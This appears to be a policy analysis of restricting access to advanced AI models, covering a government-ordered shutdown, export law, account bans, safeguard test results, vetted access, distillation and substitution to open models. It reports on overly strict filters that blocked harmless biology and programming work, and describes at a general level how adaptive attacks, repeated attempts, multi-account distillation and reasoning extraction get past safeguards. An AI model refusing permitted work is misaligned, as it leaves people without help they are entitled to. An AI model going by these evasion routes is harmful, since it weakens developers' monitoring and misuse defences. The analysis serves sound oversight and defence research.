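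The Commerce Department based the licence requirement on a provision for interim controls on emerging technologies and a rule about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the military intelligence rule as a strange basis for a requirement that also covers a Canadian office worker.

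It is unclear whether export controls even apply when someone abroad uses a hosted model. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Bureau of Industry and Security considered remote use of software to be a service, not an export. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law didn't cover it.

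Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that giving a foreign company access to a model probably doesn't count as releasing the underlying technology, although the government could claim it does because the company might eventually obtain that technology by distilling the model. Export rules already let companies show foreigners in the United States the machine-readable form of a program, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct the original code from it.

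A better argument for controls is that a model's answers might contain technical information that the law already controls, such as code for a missile guidance system. Just Security notes that a foreigner could obtain this without access to the weights. But that would justify controls only on particular kinds of answer, and the June order also covered help with a spreadsheet.

Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its powers. The government lifted the controls a week later. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that in September senators were negotiating a draft law that would give the government explicit power to block unsafe models. Anthropic had said in June that it supported such a power if the process was transparent and based on technical facts.

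### What the shutdown achieved and cost

No other restriction on AI has taken effect so quickly. The government acted three days after the models' release, and the company complied the same evening. Restoring access took two weeks for the first users and longer for everyone else. Officials could switch the models off faster than anyone could check whether the danger was real. War on the Rocks identifies the failure as the lack of a trusted procedure for checking claims of danger and choosing a proportionate response. Kessler confirmed that the letter didn't go through the review by other departments that licence applications normally get.

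The order was also imprecise, because nationality is a poor guide to who will misuse a model. As written, it allowed access to an American criminal but denied it to a British hospital's security team. It could also have kept Anthropic's foreign engineers from working on the flaw. Enforcing it by nationality would have been difficult. Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* points out that many people reach a model through their employer's internal tools, or through software agents that send requests automatically, so an account holder's nationality reveals little about who benefits. The scholar Peter Swire told Scientific American that the administration's real aim was to block everyone, Americans included.

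A complete shutdown scores at most 1 on Anderljung and Hazell's targetedness ratio, because it removes all of a model's benefits along with all of its harm. A shutdown is justified only if the model would have done more harm than good while it was off. That might be true of a model that could start a pandemic, but it is much less likely when attackers could get the same help from several other models.

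The order gave officials 18 more days. That is the strongest defence of it, but 18 days is short for the work they had in mind, and the WannaCry attack showed that organisations can take months just to install a fix. During those 18 days, about 200 firms went without a tool they had been using to repair their own systems.

The order also affected other developers. OpenAI limited its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners at the government's request. Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order setting up a voluntary review of new models (ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026)). Kessler told the committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't take part, which makes the review look less voluntary. Such a threat may be effective, but only against developers who host their models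 and fall under American law.

### How developers find and ban malicious users

Developers usually act against individual users. Anthropic's investigators find suspicious activity through automated tools, enforcement staff, outside intelligence partners and public sources (*Threat Intelligence*). They work out what the user was doing and, where they can, identify them. Then they ban the accounts and use what they learned to improve the safeguards.

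The most detailed published count covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It leaves out bans with too little detail to analyse. About two-thirds of the 832 used AI to write malware or other attack tools, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). Anthropic also found attackers using AI more in the later, more complex stages of an attack, after they had got into a network.

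A later report, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyberattacks, surveillance, fraud and biological research. All but one involved Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models. The exception was a case of distillation from a Fable or Mythos model (The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*). Fable's stricter safeguards may explain why it appears so rarely, but it was on sale for less than three months of the period, and attackers had little reason to try to get past its safeguards if an older model met their needs.

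OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024, and that most had added AI to methods they already used. In January 2025, Google reported that government-backed hackers from more than 20 countries had used its Gemini models, mainly to work faster. The companies count different things, so these figures don't show which has more misuse or catches a larger share of it.

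Bans often come after some of the harm has been done. The criminal who used Claude for extortion in 2025 had already stolen the data. Anthropic took ten days to map the Chinese espionage operation that autumn, banning accounts as it found them, but the attackers had already got into a few targets. The attacker who used commercial AI services to break into network security devices operated for over five weeks. A ban can end an operation and give victims a warning, but it can't return stolen data. A late ban would matter far more in a biological attack, although investigators might have months to notice the preparations.

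Companies report on their own enforcement and choose which cases to publish. Anthropic describes its September cases as the most notable it found, not as typical misuse, according to an Associated Press story carried by WDBO. Developers benefit from appearing vigilant, and their reports cannot include users they failed to notice.

Outsiders could estimate the number of missed cases with a method biologists use to count fish. Suppose a developer finds n₁ malicious operations that used its model, security firms independently find n₂, and m appear on both lists. The total is then roughly

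N = n₁ × n₂ / m

If the developer found 100 attackers, the firms found 50, and only 10 appeared on both lists, the estimated total would be about 500, and the developer would have caught about one in five. Both sides probably tend to notice the same clumsy attackers, which would make this estimate too low. A rough estimate would still be more informative than a count of bans.

### How well safeguards hold under test

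The best published measurements are of filters meant to block questions about chemical and biological weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's researchers tested such filters against 10,000 computer-generated disguised requests and found that they cut the share that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. In a later public contest, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to defeat a version of the system, and four got through all eight levels. A newer version, described by the company in January 2026, needs much less computing power and refuses fewer harmless requests.

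| | 2025 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 4.4% of automated attempts succeeded | One serious weakness in 1,700 hours of expert testing |
| Harmless requests refused | 0.38 percentage points more than before | 0.05% |
| Added computing cost | 24% | About 1% |

The company ran or commissioned these tests itself. Independent researchers have often found safeguards weaker than their developers reported. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) re-examined 12 published defences, including some against harmful requests and some against instructions hidden in documents. Most of the developers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Several of the researchers worked at the leading AI companies, so this wasn't a hostile review by outsiders.

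A low success rate also offers less protection if the attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 4.4% chance of success, there would be an 89% chance that at least one of 50 attempts succeeded. Real attempts aren't independent, because a filter that blocks one disguise usually blocks it again. But repeated attempts can still improve an attacker's odds, so filters need to be backed by account monitoring, which lets the developer use failed attempts as grounds to review an account.

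False alarms limit what a developer can do with those warnings. If a share p of requests is harmful, and a filter catches a share c of these while also stopping a share f of harmless ones, the share of stopped requests that are really harmful is

cp / (cp + f(1 − p))

Suppose one request in 100,000 is harmful, and a filter blocks 95% of harmful requests and 0.05% of harmless ones. Fewer than 2% of the blocked requests will then be harmful. A developer can reasonably refuse all the blocked requests, but if it banned every account that triggered the filter once, nearly everyone banned would be innocent.

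Fable's strict filters limited legitimate use. Anthropic said at launch that it had made the safeguards stricter than would be ideal. They diverted almost all biology questions, including harmless ones about symptoms or laboratory results, to a less capable Claude model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that retraining the filter in August reduced these diversions by about 85% in the company's own tests. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, so the company conceded that Fable wasn't usable for professional biology research.

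The response to the June dispute also made cybersecurity filters stricter. Anthropic trained a new filter that stopped the technique Amazon had reported in over 99% of cases, but it also interrupted ordinary programming more often. The 99% figure is little evidence of how well the filter stops techniques nobody has reported yet. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 a few months later, it loosened the filters, and programmers could expect about 60% fewer interruptions (Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*). Part of the reduction came from letting everyone use the model to find software flaws, though not to build exploits. The government had forced the earlier model offline after a report consisting mostly of such searches, so either the government or Anthropic was probably wrong about whether to allow them.

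Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, have since begun drafting a common scale for how serious a bypass is. It would consider how much the bypass adds to what other tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could use it, and how easily others could find it. Anthropic says Amazon's finding would have scored low on the first criterion. The scale would be useful mainly if someone other than the developer did the scoring.

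### Vetted access in practice

Anthropic, like OpenAI, now loosens restrictions for vetted users. By the release of Fable 5.1 it had two programmes for this, one for defensive security and one for the life sciences, which it designed with the American government. Both are meant to give approved people and organisations access to Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards. A biologist approved for the second programme is still subject to the cybersecurity restrictions. At launch only American organisations could use Mythos 5.1, so hospitals, researchers and infrastructure companies elsewhere had to wait.

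There is very little evidence on whether vetting keeps the wrong people out. Anthropic's announcement doesn't include the number of applicants it rejected or approved users it later removed. None of the misuse cases in the company's September report involved Mythos, which is encouraging, but few people could use Mythos, and an approved user who wanted to cause harm would take care to look normal. Approved users of early Meta and Mistral models leaked the weights, which shows that trusted people sometimes break the rules, but approved Mythos users never receive its weights.

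An identity check can confirm who applicants are, but not what they will do. It should work best against people with a false identity or a criminal record, and worst against someone with a private motive, a clean record and a job at a respectable company. A programme also becomes harder to police as it grows. If one approved user in 5,000 had bad intentions, a programme with 200 members would probably have none, while one with 20,000 would have about four. Those four could do serious damage with a model that refuses very little, especially in biology.

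Monitoring after approval therefore matters at least as much as the initial check, but customers dislike it. Anthropic first required businesses to let it keep their Fable data for 30 days so that it could investigate misuse. It later offered a system in which the data stays in the customer's own cloud storage, automated detection continues, and the customer does any human review by default. A bank has good reasons to want this arrangement, but if someone at the customer's company misuses the model, that person's colleagues may be the ones reviewing the alerts. Developers could test their own vetting by hiring investigators to apply under plausible false pretences, then publishing how many were approved and how quickly monitoring caught them.

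### How distillation turns access into weights

Distillation, in which a developer trains a student model on another model's answers, can transfer capabilities from a closed model to an open one. Once the developer publishes the student's weights, anyone can use those capabilities without the filters, account checks and monitoring that applied to the original.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges.

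| Developer | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|
| MiniMax | More than 13 million |
| Moonshot | More than 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 |

The same month, Google described a campaign of more than 100,000 requests meant to copy Gemini's reasoning, and OpenAI told a House committee that people linked to DeepSeek had tried to get around its access restrictions. All three companies compete with the developers they accused, and they published little of the data behind their claims.

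Developers find distillation hard to stop partly because the requests can be spread over many accounts. Sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts is an average of about 670 each, which a single customer in Anthropic's lowest paid tier could send in 15 minutes under the limits of May 2026. Caps on each account therefore don't prevent this, and the developer has to notice that thousands of accounts are sending similar prompts or share payment details. Such a search will also turn up universities and companies that test models on a large scale.

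Developers can also hide a model's full reasoning, which makes its answers less useful for training other models but harder for honest users to check. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic closed a publicly known route for extracting that reasoning, but at first only for new accounts, because some customers' software relied on the same feature. Someone who already had thousands of accounts could keep extracting the reasoning for a while. Distillation already costs money because the copier pays for the answers, and stronger identity checks would add to that cost by making fake accounts more expensive.

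Specialists disagree about how much capability distillation transfers. Amodei thinks it can bring Chinese models to within a few months of the American frontier, while Nathan Lambert and Dean Ball doubt that it explains much of Kimi K3's performance. Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges produced too little text to replace the main stage of training. At 2,000 tokens each, they would total about 7 billion tokens, less than 0.05% of the 15.5 trillion on which Moonshot trained its earlier model Kimi K2.

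Distillation could still matter a good deal later. Researchers have fine-tuned capable student models on only 1,000 good examples, and 7 billion tokens is a lot of material for teaching a model to reason through problems or use tools. A company with a strong base model could save months of work this way. But a company able to build such a model can also produce its own examples, as Z.ai did when it let GLM-5.3 practise hacking. So distillation probably helps such companies catch up sooner, but they could catch up without it. To test this, researchers could train two copies of the same open base model, one on a teacher's answers and the other through its own practice, using the same amount of computing for each, and compare them on hacking tasks.

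### Where blocked users go next

A user blocked by one developer can try another developer's model, which limits every measure in this section. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* notes that two Chinese open-weight models, Kimi K2.7-Code and GLM-5.2, appeared around the time of the June shutdown. Neither matched Mythos, but both were good enough for many attacks. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a closed model, came close to Anthropic's Mythos Preview on a simulated network attack by the UK's AI Security Institute, succeeding in two of ten attempts compared with three for Mythos Preview.

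How much harm a block prevents depends on how many people switch and how useful the substitute is. If a share d of blocked users moves to another model, and that model is r times as useful to them as the first, the share of harm prevented is

1 − d × r

If half of the people blocked from a hosted model switch to one that is 80% as useful, the block prevents 60% of the harm. If 95% switch to one that is 90% as useful, it prevents about 15%. A novice might give up after a refusal, or not know how to run another model, but an organised gang would almost certainly switch. The value of access control therefore depends heavily on the attacker, but nobody has measured what share of any group switches.

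Anthropic could start with the 832 accounts it has studied. When police or security firms later come across the same people, they could record whether those people had stopped, returned under another name or moved to an open-weight model. Developers could also share scrambled versions of banned customers' payment details with the companies that host open models, which would count the matches without learning the names. The count would miss anyone running a private copy, so it would give only a minimum for how many banned customers had moved to open models.

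Banned users' attempts to return are another clue to whether open-weight models can replace hosted ones for misuse. Developers can often recognise these users by their methods or equipment. If the share who tried to return fell sharply after the release of a strong open-weight model such as GLM-5.3, while overall cybercrime didn't fall, many had probably found the open model good enough. If they kept trying despite the risk of another ban, hosted models would still offer them something they couldn't download.
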